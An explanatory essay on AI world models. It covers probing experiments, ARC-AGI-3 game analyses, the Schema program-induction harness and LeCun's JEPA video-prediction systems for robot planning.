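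Directly comparing systems that update their weights with systems that keep them fixed would help more than further argument. Asawa and colleagues tested no method that updates weights, although their benchmark accepts any kind of system and they hope others will add some. A fair test would give both kinds of system the same experience and measure their old abilities before and after. Systems with fixed weights would need this check too, since Sonnet won almost two-thirds less at poker with a notepad than without one.

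## World models inside language models and in the notes they write

Spark, the memory service in the banking study, stores rules of the form "when this happens, do that". Each rule helps only in situations like the one it came from. An agent that knew how the bank's system worked could also handle cases that no rule describes, by predicting what each action would do. To make those predictions it needs a world model, and Marcus argues that language models don't form one.

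In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025), Marcus defined a world model as a lasting, stable representation of a set of things in some part of the world, which the system can update as they change. Simple examples are a database of people and their addresses, and the part of a video game's code that tracks where each character is. An ant seems to have one too. It wanders in search of food and then walks straight home, because it has updated an estimate of its own position along the way. Marcus says a world model can be incomplete but has to be trustworthy.

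He says language models are an attempt to do without a world model. An engineer can point to a person's entry in a database and to the procedure that changes it, but nobody can do that in a language model, because its knowledge of the person is spread over billions of weights.

Marcus's main evidence is chess. The first few moves of a game are so well documented that a system can copy them, but by the middle of the game there are billions of possible positions, so a player has to know where the pieces are. ChatGPT correctly told Marcus that a queen can't jump over a knight, then did so in a game with one of his readers. Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist who plays automated games against these models, got OpenAI's o3 to make illegal moves within four and six moves. Marcus reported that Acher found the same weakness in GPT-5 when it came out that August.

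The illegal moves show that these models didn't track the board reliably, but the models may still have represented it, since people who play chess without looking at the board also make illegal moves. To find out, researchers need a way to examine the network's internals.

### Finding a board inside a network

A language model could hold a world model in the numbers its network computes, or write one out as rules, notes or code. The best-known evidence for the first kind comes from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line.

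In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the same type as GPT on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3, D3, C4, and the network learned to predict the next one. Its training data did not include the board or the rules. After training, about one in 10,000 of its predicted moves was illegal.

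The list of moves doesn't directly show who owns a square, because a disc can change colour many times. The network might have learned to track the board, or it might have found a shortcut. Li's team used a probe to tell which:

1. They gave the network part of a game and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes the moves.
2. They trained a small separate network, the probe, to predict from those numbers whether each square was empty, black or white.
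3. They tested the probe on games it had not trained on.
4. They did the same with an untrained copy of the game network, in case the probe was working out the board by itself.

The probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong when reading the trained network's activations and about 26% wrong when reading the untrained network's, so training had made the position much easier to read.

A network can contain information that it never uses, so Li's team also changed the activations until the probe's output showed that a certain disc had flipped. The network's predictions then shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board, which is stronger evidence than the probe alone. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) includes being causal and nontrivial among the conditions worth checking before saying that a network has a world model.

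Marcus accepted the Othello result as the only solid one he had seen, and said that as far as he knew nobody had found such a model in a more complicated game. But Adam Karvonen had found one in 2024, in a network trained on the written moves of chess games. His probe recovered the board position with around 99% accuracy. The network was trained only on chess, so the result doesn't show that a general chatbot keeps track of the board.

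### Correct turns from an incoherent map

A probe can also overstate how good a network's world model is. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. Given a start, a destination and the turns so far, the networks predicted a legal next turn nearly every time. A probe could usually recover the current intersection too.

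Vafa's team then tested whether the network's many predictions fitted a single map. Suppose two taxis with the same destination reach the same corner by different routes. Whatever the first can legally do next, the second can do too. In symbols, two routes r and s lead to the same state if

r followed by c is legal exactly when s followed by c is legal, for every continuation c

A network with a coherent map should treat two routes to the same corner alike and routes to different corners differently. The taxi networks often failed to do this. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' predictions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of them running over others at impossible angles.

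Despite its incoherent map, the network completed nearly 100% of ordinary rides correctly, but this fell to about two-thirds when the researchers forced a detour at about 1% of the turns. Networks trained on random rides had more coherent maps than those trained on efficient ones, probably because random rides go down streets that a sensible driver would avoid. The map results come from small networks trained only on taxi rides, so *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn’t Have a Coherent Understanding*, in Communications of the ACM, went too far when it summed the research up as showing that even the best large language models form no true model of the world.

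### Orbits without gravity

A year later, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and other colleagues asked the same question about physics. They trained a network on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly. Newton explained such orbits with one law:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. If the network had learned something equivalent to this law, a little further training should have been enough for it to predict the forces. The researchers gave it that training and then had a program search for the formula that best matched its predictions. The formula looked nothing like Newton's law, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

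This is less surprising than it sounds, because planets in a simple solar system move along ellipses, and one can continue an ellipse without knowing about force. Kepler described the orbits decades before Newton explained them. But Newton's law also covers a falling apple, which Kepler's description does not.

Whether the taxi and orbit networks had world models therefore depends on the definition. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* collects several from the research literature. Under one of them, a representation need only preserve as much of the environment's causal structure as the system's tasks require. The taxi network arguably meets that definition on normal rides, but it fails Marcus's because a map that fails after a detour isn't stable.

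### Chess and hidden models in 2026

These experiments date from 2022 to 2025 and used small networks that the researchers built themselves. Outsiders can't repeat them on GPT-6 Astra because only OpenAI can see its weights and activations, so the newer evidence about the leading models comes from their behaviour.

On chess, the newer evidence still supports Marcus. *ChessArena* (Liu, 2026) tested 13 language models in more than 800 games. None of them beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that chose its moves at random. After extra training on chess, a model with 8 billion weights played nearly as well as much larger reasoning models, so the general models' weakness comes at least partly from their training rather than from a fixed limit of the method. The study appeared in July 2026, two months before Astra.

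*General agents need world models* (2025) proves that any agent that reliably reaches many different goals of several steps each must contain a world model. The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose we want to know how often a door opens when the agent pushes it. We offer the agent a choice of two goals. It reaches the first if the door opens at most 3 times in 10 pushes, and the second if the door opens more often. A competent agent picks the goal that is more likely to succeed. We then repeat the offer with 4, 5 and 6 in place of 3, and use the point at which the agent switches goals to estimate the probability that its choices imply.

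The theorem is consistent with the taxi results because the taxi network did not reliably reach its destination after detours. It therefore wasn't a competent agent in the theorem's sense and needn't have had a good map. The model in the theorem could take any form, including a table, a formula, or a pattern of activations that no person could interpret, whereas Marcus wants one that engineers can find and correct.

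### What went wrong in 160 replays

A model's theory of its environment is much easier to inspect when the model writes it down. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games to learn why the two models had scored only 0.43% and 0.18% on the benchmark's games, which come without instructions. The staff wrote the correct strategy for each game and had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it. People then checked the findings by hand.

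The most common failure was to identify an action's effect without working out how to use it. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a target pattern. By the sixth move, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified one key that turned the bucket and another that poured or dipped. It never combined the two facts into a plan, and it scored 0%.

Models also mistook the games for ones in their training data, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook a key-matching game for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. It then spent its moves testing rules that the key-matching game didn't have.

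Finishing a level could also mislead a model about how a game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions with an incorrect model of the game, in which a click teleported its character. The level was simple enough to finish anyway. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus kept clicking on targets until the run ended.

ARC Prize observed that Opus tended to settle quickly on a theory, often the wrong one. GPT-5.5 produced more theories, including the right one, but didn't commit to any. In a game about mirror images, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect and then went back to considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

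The analysis has two weaknesses. GPT-5.5 doesn't return its reasoning in the official test, so ARC Prize used a different setup that prompted the model to explain more, and it may have played differently there. The official harness also discards a model's private reasoning after every move, which may explain some of GPT-5.5's indecision but is a weaker explanation for Opus, which kept the same wrong theory.

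### Astra's shorthand

Four months later, Astra played the same kind of game far better, and ARC Prize singled out its notes as unusually precise and dense. This is part of one, from a game with several mechanisms that the player can lengthen, shorten and rotate:

`L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…`

"L8" is the level. The boards use numbered colours, so 8 and 14 are colours. "Hub q2" gives the rotation of the hub, counted in a numbering that Astra made up, and "8↓" presumably means that the colour-8 arm points down. "14=1" means that the colour-14 mechanism has length 1. In the same frame Astra wrote a plan:

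`extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`

The player should lengthen the colour-8 mechanism to 3, pull the colour-10 one back to 2, and then shorten the colour-8 one to 1. The order matters, presumably because the colour-8 mechanism needs to be at 3 only while the colour-10 one moves.

These notes come close to Marcus's definition. They list particular things with their properties, and Astra can change an entry after each move. Opus 4.7's failed theories, by contrast, were mostly verbal descriptions of what kind of game it might be.

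A model's notes could have little to do with how it chooses its moves, as Kambhampati found with some chains of thought. That is unlikely for Astra, which scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where it could know about earlier moves only through its notes. One could test this more directly, as Li's team did with Othello, by changing "14=1" to "14=3" in the notes and seeing whether Astra's next move changed to match.

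ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that gives the model a sandbox for running its own code. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote `maze_solver.py` to find routes. It added `combat_solver.py` when it had to deal with fights, and `patrol_solver.py` to predict where the patrols would be. A fourth program, `sync_state.py`, compared the predictions with what had happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

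### Turning a game into a program

In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness around program induction, the method that Astra used in the maze. Program induction means finding a program that reproduces a set of examples. From the pairs abc → cba and cab → bac, a system might infer a program that reverses its input. In a game, the examples are the moves the player has made and what happened after each. The player also decides which examples to collect next, so Zeng and colleagues call their version interactive program induction.

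Schema leaves all these decisions to the language model and supplies the tools:

1. The model writes a program that has two parts. One turns the board into a list of objects and their properties, and the other predicts what each action will do to them.
2. The harness runs the program on every move played so far and reports each one it predicts wrongly. The model revises the program and tries again.
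3. The model chooses a target, such as finishing the level or reaching a spot where it can test an unclear rule. The harness then searches inside the program for a series of actions that gets there. This uses no moves in the real game.
4. The harness plays the actions one at a time and compares each result with the program's prediction. At the first mismatch it cancels the rest of the plan and shows the model what happened.

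The program's job at each move is

(ô, z′) = P(z, o, a)

where o is the current board, a is the action, and z is anything the program has to remember that the board doesn't show, such as how much energy is left. P returns a predicted next board ô and an updated memory z′. A program passes step 2 only if its predictions agree with the whole history.

The figure that illustrates the method shows a game in which the player carries an orange key. The program predicted that the key would stay orange after the next move, but it turned blue, because the player had touched an object that changes its colour. In simplified form, the repair might look like this:

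```
def predict(state, action):
    new = move(state, action)
    if new.position == COLOR_CHANGER:
        new.key_color = next_color(state.key_color)
    return new
```

Without the two lines beginning with `if`, the program is wrong only about that square. Once the model adds them, the search in step 3 can use the colour changer on later levels.

A program can pass step 2 without being right. One that listed every past move and its result would pass, but it couldn't predict the result of the next move. Step 4 catches such programs because it requires them to predict a result before anyone has seen it.

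### How well Schema worked

Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with ordinary coding harnesses on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, using Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's. These coding harnesses also let a model keep notes and run code.

| Model | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
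| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

Without any tools, the same models scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. Fable 5 in Schema finished all 25 games using 57% as many actions as the human baseline. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models already had the ability to understand unfamiliar environments but needed the right harness to use it.

These scores are from the public games, so they aren't comparable with Astra's official scores. Two other tests make it less likely that Schema is merely tailored to ARC's games. The first is DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. In one of them, the agent asks whether strings of letters satisfy a rule and then has to classify new strings, losing a life for each mistake. With Astra as the model, Schema won 19, 20 and 21 of the 21 public games at medium, high and maximum reasoning effort. In the basic harness, Astra won 11, 16 and 19. Schema's advantage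 shrinks from eight games to two as reasoning effort increases, which suggests that the harness helps less when the model reasons for longer.

The other test is MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms in which the player looks for 100 gems. Over 36 hours, Astra in Schema found 33 gems and visited 139 rooms in 27,819 actions. The median among the 50 best human players was 29 gems and about 137 rooms, and they took an average of 65,876 actions. At about action 2,600, the model had learned that a player on ice keeps sliding until something blocks the way or the ice ends. About 25,000 actions later, after the harness had compacted the history at least 20 times, the program applied the rule in a room it hadn't seen before. It found a route of 38 actions and predicted every step correctly. A rule in a program evidently survives summarizing better than one that exists only in the conversation.

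To see what each part of Schema contributed, Zeng and colleagues removed one at a time and ran Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete Schema | 72.9% |
| No checking against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No comparison of predictions with results during play | 52.4% |

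Writing the world model as a program added 14 points, but stopping a plan when a prediction failed added more than 20, because it limited the harm from errors in the world model. Without that check, 58% of the language model's actions came after its plan had gone wrong. In one level of the key game, it assumed that it could refuel at the same station twice and took 42 more actions after the first sign that it couldn't.

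The check against past moves guarded against a different problem, in which a change that helps on the current level breaks predictions of earlier moves. In the mirror game, Opus 4.8 changed its program to identify the piece it was moving. This improved predictions on the current level, but without the check, the program's agreement with the full history fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. With the check, the final program reproduced 99.6% of the history. The failure resembles catastrophic forgetting, but in a program the harness can find the damage by rerunning the old cases.

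The search saved actions once the model had learned the rules. On another level of the key game, a model that correctly predicted all 252 recorded moves still took 233 actions when it had to plan the route without the search. The complete Schema took 65.

### Does Astra confirm Marcus's criticism or answer it?

Marcus (2026) published *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* the day Astra appeared. He called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic world models in some of its most impressive work, but said his reaction was very tentative. He considers the robustness of this ability the key question. He expects Astra to do best where a program can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He regrets that OpenAI has said so little about how the system works.

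Part of his claim, that explicit structure helps a neural network act in an unfamiliar world, is well supported by these games. Astra did well with a compact list of objects, properties and rules, and in Schema's tests an explicit program helped Opus 4.8 more than prose did.

In June 2025, however, Marcus also wrote that developers hope proper world models will emerge from training, "but they don't". Astra's network worked out the objects and rules of ARC-AGI-3's hidden games and chose its own notation, without any engineer writing a model of the games for it. In ARC Prize's two official harnesses, it did so without running any code. This answers Marcus's criticism for small games with fixed rules.

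It wouldn't be enough for Marcus to reply that the notation works because it is made of symbols. The o3 model also wrote long chains of thought in words and numbers, and he used its chess as evidence that language models lack world models. If any written text counts as the symbolic part of a hybrid, then o3 was a hybrid too, and his theory would have predicted success for both. A narrower version, in which the system must use a formal program, fits Schema's results with older models but not Astra's 99.9%. However, the private reasoning that ARC Prize couldn't see may contain something very like a program.

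The ARC results also don't show that Astra would play legal chess or keep a coherent map of New York. A model can write a good list of objects for one game while its weights hold inconsistent facts about something else. This may matter less in practice than it used to, because a user can ask the model to write down the board after every move. The remaining worry is that the model won't do so unless asked.

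### Noise, open-ended goals and changing rules

ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic, and Schema's check depends on that because a single wrong prediction then proves that the program is wrong. If 1% of moves had a random result, a correct program would match all 252 moves in a history only 8% of the time (0.99²⁵² ≈ 0.08), and the harness would reject it otherwise. The harness would also cancel about a third of all 38-step plans because of random mismatches. If the model tried to repair each mismatch, it would fill the program with rules to explain random results.

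The usual remedy is to have the program predict probabilities, and to compare programs by how probable they make the evidence. Suppose a key has opened a door 18 times out of 20. One program predicts that the key always works except for a 1% glitch, and the other predicts that it works 90% of the time. The first gives the record a probability of 0.99¹⁸ × 0.01², or about 0.00008, and the second gives it 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², or about 0.0015. The evidence favours the second by a factor of 18, but doesn't rule out the first. Because one test can no longer settle a question, the agent needs more actions to learn the same rule.

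In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, proposes to build AI around programs of this kind. A language model would translate what people say into probabilistic programs, and the programs would do the reasoning. He doubts that world models will simply emerge from prediction, and notes that mice build models of their surroundings with tiny brains and no text. Schema gives the language model a much bigger role, since it decides what to test and writes the rules itself. But Tenenbaum also expects coding agents to cut the time for writing such models from weeks to a day or less, so the two approaches may be compatible.

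A planner also needs a goal. Every ARC game has a winning state, and MazeBench has gems to count. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* describes a 2026 paper in which Julian Togelius and colleagues wrote that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it hasn't seen. Given Astra's results, that no longer holds for short puzzle games. Their other example, the open-world western *Red Dead Redemption*, is harder to dismiss. Each mission has a clear end, but players decide for themselves what they want from the game as a whole, so a search procedure has no defined goal to look for across the whole game.

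At work, the missing description is often in someone's head. In late November 2026 the blogger Zvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, though he adds that most of the feedback he saw was negative. It fits the other evidence, because a game gives feedback on a wrong theory after every move, while a user may not see the mistake until the work is finished.

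Rules can also change. Schema requires its program to agree with the whole history, which helps while the rules stay the same. If a company changes how it records prices, a program that fits the new records will contradict the old ones. The model would have to write the date of the change into the program, or the harness would have to discard old evidence, which would bring back the difficulty that agents had with the altered database.

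World models written as programs depend above all on a world that divides neatly into objects. Researchers wrote such models by hand decades ago. Quanta Magazine recounts that in the late 1960s a system called SHRDLU could answer questions about a tabletop of simulated blocks, but the approach didn't scale up to realistic settings. Language models remove the need to write the rules by hand. Astra had written 2,012 lines of code in MazeBench after about 20,000 actions, which shows that a program can keep growing without becoming unusable. Writing programs doesn't help much with a cook's ladle, though, because its path through the batter depends on thickness, speed and the angle of the wrist, which nobody has listed as objects and which a camera records only as changing patches of colour.

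## World models of the physical world learned from video

LeCun proposes training a network directly on camera pixels, so that it could learn about batter and wrists without anyone listing them as objects. The network would learn from a great deal of video which features of a scene matter, and predict how they will change when a robot acts.

### How much a child has seen

LeCun supports the proposal with a calculation. Children are awake for about 16,000 hours before they turn four. About two million nerve fibres run from the eyes to the brain, and he allows one byte per second for each:

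16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

A token of text takes about three bytes, so the roughly 20 trillion tokens that might train a large language model come to 60 terabytes. In slides from September 2025, LeCun (2025) used 30 trillion tokens, or 90 terabytes. By either estimate, the child has received more data through the eyes than the model has from text. Dina reports that LeCun concluded a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

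The result depends heavily on the rate assumed per fibre. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records an earlier version of the calculation, which assumed ten bytes per second for each fibre and 10 trillion tokens of text, and gave the child 50 times as much data as the model. The current version gives the child less than twice as much. Some estimates put the total flow through the optic nerves at only 1 to 10 megabits per second. The child would then receive between 7 and 72 terabytes, which might well be less than the text.

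The calculation shows that vision supplies data on about the same scale as all the text a model is trained on. Much of it concerns things people rarely write down, such as how a wet towel folds. But the number of bytes doesn't measure how much knowledge the data contains, since two successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while a page of a physics textbook may record what many people took decades to work out. LeCun accepts that video is redundant and says the redundancy makes it useful, because a network that learns by predicting hidden parts of its data needs the visible parts to contain clues.

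The comparison also leaves out that children touch and move things, and that evolution shaped their brains before they saw anything. The amount of video can't be the whole explanation either. Meta's V-JEPA 2, the best-known system of the kind LeCun wants, trained on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times the hours a four-year-old has been awake, but it is nowhere near as capable as a four-year-old.

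### The cat, the teenager and the dishwasher

LeCun (2026) also uses everyday examples as evidence. In slides from April 2026, he writes that any house cat can plan highly complex actions, any ten-year-old can clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher without training, and 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. AI systems can pass the bar exam and prove theorems, he continues, but there is no domestic robot and no car that can drive itself anywhere. He calls this Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec: what is easy for people is hard for AI, and vice versa.

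The comparison between language models and a cat is supposed to show that size isn't the problem. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* quotes LeCun's 2024 estimate that a cat's brain has 800 million neurons with about 2,000 connections each. That makes 1.6 trillion connections, about as many as the weights in the largest language models of the time. The comparison is loose because a connection between neurons does a more complicated job than a weight.

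One reply to the driving example is that the teenager has already spent 17 years learning how objects move. LeCun agrees, and says the interesting problem is how people acquire that background knowledge. In Chollet's terms, the teenager starts with large priors, and LeCun wants machines to get theirs by watching. The example is also less striking now that driverless taxis carry passengers in parts of several cities, though they depend on far more driving data than any teenager gets. The dishwasher example is harder to dismiss because the child succeeds on the first request, in a kitchen that may be unfamiliar.

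### Predicting descriptions instead of pixels

LeCun's design for learning from video is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes to describe something, such as a small piece of a video. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained their system like this:

1. Software cuts a video clip into small blocks, each 16 pixels high, 16 pixels wide and two frames long, and hides some of them.
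2. A network called the encoder turns each visible block into a list of numbers, its description.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives these descriptions and the positions of the hidden blocks. It predicts the descriptions of the hidden blocks.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and produces the descriptions that the predictor should have given.
5. The training procedure measures the difference and adjusts the encoder and the predictor to make it smaller.

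In symbols, training minimizes

error = | P(E(x), m) − Ē(y) |

where x is the clip with blocks hidden, y the complete clip, m the positions of the hidden blocks, E the encoder, Ē its slow copy and P the predictor.

The system never has to reproduce the hidden pixels. Assran's team gives the example of a field of grass. A network that predicts pixels has to predict the unpredictable position of every blade, whereas the encoder can leave out the blades and keep the path of a moving ball. The encoder's descriptions are abstract because they omit such details, but they can contain more numbers than the pixels do. For one frame of 256 × 256 pixels, V-JEPA 2's largest encoder produces about 360,000 numbers, while the pixels take about 197,000.

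This freedom means the encoder could give every block the same description, such as a row of zeros. The predictor would then predict zeros every time, and the error would be zero although the network had learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse and have several ways to prevent it.

V-JEPA 2 uses the slow copy, Ē. After each training step, every weight in Ē moves a small fraction of the way towards the corresponding weight in E. Training doesn't adjust Ē to reduce the error, so the predictor has to match a target that the encoder can't immediately change to make the match easier. This prevents collapse in practice, but the formula doesn't rule it out, since identical descriptions would still give an error of zero.

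A newer remedy, SIGReg, adds a penalty to the error that pushes the descriptions of many different moments to spread out evenly in a cloud, bell-shaped in every direction. Identical descriptions form a single point, so they get a heavy penalty. A developer can also train the encoder first and then freeze it, which prevents the descriptions from collapsing afterward but also stops them from improving.

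Preventing collapse doesn't ensure that the descriptions contain what a robot needs. Training favours predictable features, so it may leave out important ones that are hard to predict, such as a pedestrian's next step, along with usually irrelevant ones, such as the movements of leaves. Ordinary JEPA models also predict a single future, so if a ball may roll left or right, the prediction may fall somewhere in between. *VJEPA* (2026) proposes predicting a range of possible descriptions with their probabilities.

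### Surprise as a test of physics

Researchers use a JEPA model's prediction error as a measure of surprise to test intuitive physics, the everyday expectations about objects that infants seem to have. They show the model two nearly identical videos of a ball rolling behind a screen. In one the ball comes out the other side, and in the other it vanishes. A model that expects objects to persist should make a larger error on the second.

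In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta reported that V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, chose correctly in about 98% of pairs on one such test. Models that predict pixels and language models that accept video did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. This is LeCun's best evidence that predicting abstract descriptions teaches a network something about physics. But the test's scenes were simple, and in June 2025 another team at Meta released IntPhys 2, a harder version with more realistic and varied scenes. People got nearly every pair right, while most models were close to chance.

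A related test, MVP, uses pairs of similar videos that have different answers to the same question, and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both. Guessing gives 25% and people score about 93%. Assran's team connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model with 8 billion weights and reached 44.5%, a leading score for a model of this size but less than half the human one. All of these results date from 2025, so they don't show how well a model like GPT-6 Astra would do.

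V-JEPA 2 did better at anticipating what people do next. Given kitchen video that ends one second before an action, it had five guesses to name the action from more than 3,500 possibilities. It scored 39.7%, averaged across the types of action. The best earlier system, built on a language model with 8 billion weights, scored 27.6%, and even a version of V-JEPA 2 with 300 million weights scored 32.7%. V-JEPA 2's accuracy fell as it had to predict further ahead.

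### Imagining a movement before making it

Watching videos doesn't tell a network what its own actions will do, because the videos don't record any. Assran's team therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with a record of the gripper's position. This predictor receives the current description and a proposed movement, and predicts the next description. The result, V-JEPA 2-AC, controls an arm as follows:

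1. A person supplies a picture of the goal, for example the gripper closed around a cup. The encoder describes this picture and the camera's current view.
2. The planner draws 800 possible movements at random. None can move the gripper more than about 13 centimetres.
3. The predictor works out the description of the scene that would follow each movement.
4. The planner measures how far each predicted description is from the description of the goal, and keeps the closest ones.
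5. It draws 800 new movements near those and repeats the process, ten rounds in all.
6. The arm makes the resulting movement, the camera records a new view, and the cycle starts again.

This is the loop in LeCun's 2022 paper, with the distance to the goal picture as the cost function. The planner can also simulate a series of movements, carry out only the first, and plan again from the next camera view to correct its errors.

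Assran's team tested V-JEPA 2-AC, without further training, on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a 2024 robot model trained to imitate recorded robot movements. Each percentage is based on 20 attempts, ten in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
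| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The improvement over Octo is large, and it came from much less robot data. V-JEPA 2-AC used about 23,000 recorded movements, while Octo had learned from more than a million before the team trained it further on the same collection of videos. But 80% success in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate from about 56% to 94%. It's also odd that the arm picked up and placed the box 65% of the time but grasped it only 25% of the time, since placing it requires grasping it. The tasks must have differed in some important way, perhaps in the help the planner received.

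In the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied the higher level of the plan, and V-JEPA 2-AC worked out the movements needed to carry it out. The team gave the planner three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The planner worked towards the first for four movements, the second for ten, and the third for four. In the timed test, it planned only one movement ahead.

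*Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) points out that these were controlled laboratories and that the system had already trained on robot video. The team also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked. The robot's base is often out of view, which makes it hard for the model to tell which way the arm will go when it moves "forward". The team reports no success rate for a person operating the arm by remote control, who would presumably rarely fail to pick up a cup.

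### A hierarchy at last

Planning further ahead is difficult because the predictor's errors add up when it predicts from its own predictions, and because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. LeCun has always proposed planning at several levels to deal with this, and his new company now has a working version. In *H-JEPA* (October 2026), Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, trained stacks of up to four JEPA models. They started from the design in *LeWorldModel* (2026), which learns its encoder and predictor together, directly from pixels.

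Each level in H-JEPA has its own way of describing the state and predicts twice as far ahead per step as the level below. Planning starts at the top level, which looks for a short series of large steps that leads to the goal. The first state it predicts becomes the target for the level below, and so on down to the bottom level, which chooses the actual movements.

The clearest test used a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, which had to walk through a maze to a place shown in a picture. The ant succeeded 18% of the time with one level, 39% with two, 73% with three and 63% with four. The three-level version also needed less computing for planning than the single-level one.

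An intuitive explanation for the gain is that a one-level planner compares everything in its predicted scene with the goal picture, including the pose of the ant's legs, though only the ant's position matters. The legs swing quickly while the position changes slowly. The higher levels kept the position but lost most of the information about the legs, because nobody can predict a leg's angle many steps ahead. LeCun had predicted this kind of abstraction, and the model learned it without being programmed to. Planning at the higher levels was also necessary, since scoring the outcomes with those levels' descriptions alone gave at most 31% success.

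Zhang and colleagues found little abstraction of this kind in tasks that involved moving objects, because everything in those scenes changes at a similar speed. This matters for household robots, which mostly have to move objects. Extra levels still helped a simulated arm pick up a cube. In a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, two levels helped but three did badly, probably because most of the recordings were too short to train the upper levels. The three-level model could use only 58% of the data available to the single-level model, and the four-level model only 14%.

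The hierarchy is also still shallow. If the lowest level takes one-second steps and each higher level doubles the step length, it would take 12 more levels to reach steps of about an hour (2¹² seconds is 68 minutes), which is how far ahead LeCun's crêpe cook plans. Larger jumps between levels would reduce that number but make each level's prediction harder.

All these success rates come from simulations with a fixed camera and background. Zhang and colleagues also trained H-JEPA on video of real robots, but they compared its plans with the recordings instead of having a robot carry them out.

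*WARP-JEPA* (2026), a November paper on planning with such hierarchies, lists several problems. The search is slow and can get stuck on a mediocre plan. It can also choose actions unlike any in the training data, where the predictor is unreliable. A mistake at an upper level then gives every level below it the wrong target.

These weaknesses bear on a safety claim by LeCun. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes him as saying that people can give such systems goals, and that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". The design guarantees less than that. The planner searches for actions whose predicted result is close to the goal, so it may choose an action because the prediction is wrong. Even a perfect prediction helps only if the distance between the system's descriptions of the result and the goal measures what the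 person wanted.

### Generating the world as video

Other researchers prefer networks that generate the future as images. According to Ars Technica's *Simulating everything, sort of* (2026), the label "world models" now covers systems that aim to simulate the physical world or a useful approximation of it. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, released in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can move through at 24 frames per second and that stays consistent for a few minutes. World Labs' systems build three-dimensional scenes out of millions of tiny particles.

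These systems can also learn how a world responds to actions. General Intuition and Kyutai trained MIRA on 10,000 hours of the car-football game *Rocket League*. ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille* reports that MIRA simulates a match for four players at 20 frames per second and responds to their key presses. Video games are convenient for this training because the recordings can include the players' actions, which ordinary video lacks.

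Assran's team compared JEPA with NVIDIA's Cosmos, a video-generating model trained on 20 million hours of video. They trained Cosmos further on the robot recordings and, in one of the two laboratories, had it plan in the same way as V-JEPA 2-AC. Cosmos reached a position 80% of the time and grasped the box 20% of the time, but it never grasped the cup or completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2-AC completed 80% of pick-and-place tasks with the cup and 50% with the box.

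Speed was part of the difference. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many possibilities, so it predicted each result about 150 times as fast. Picking up and placing an object took 18 movements, which meant over an hour with Cosmos and about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC.

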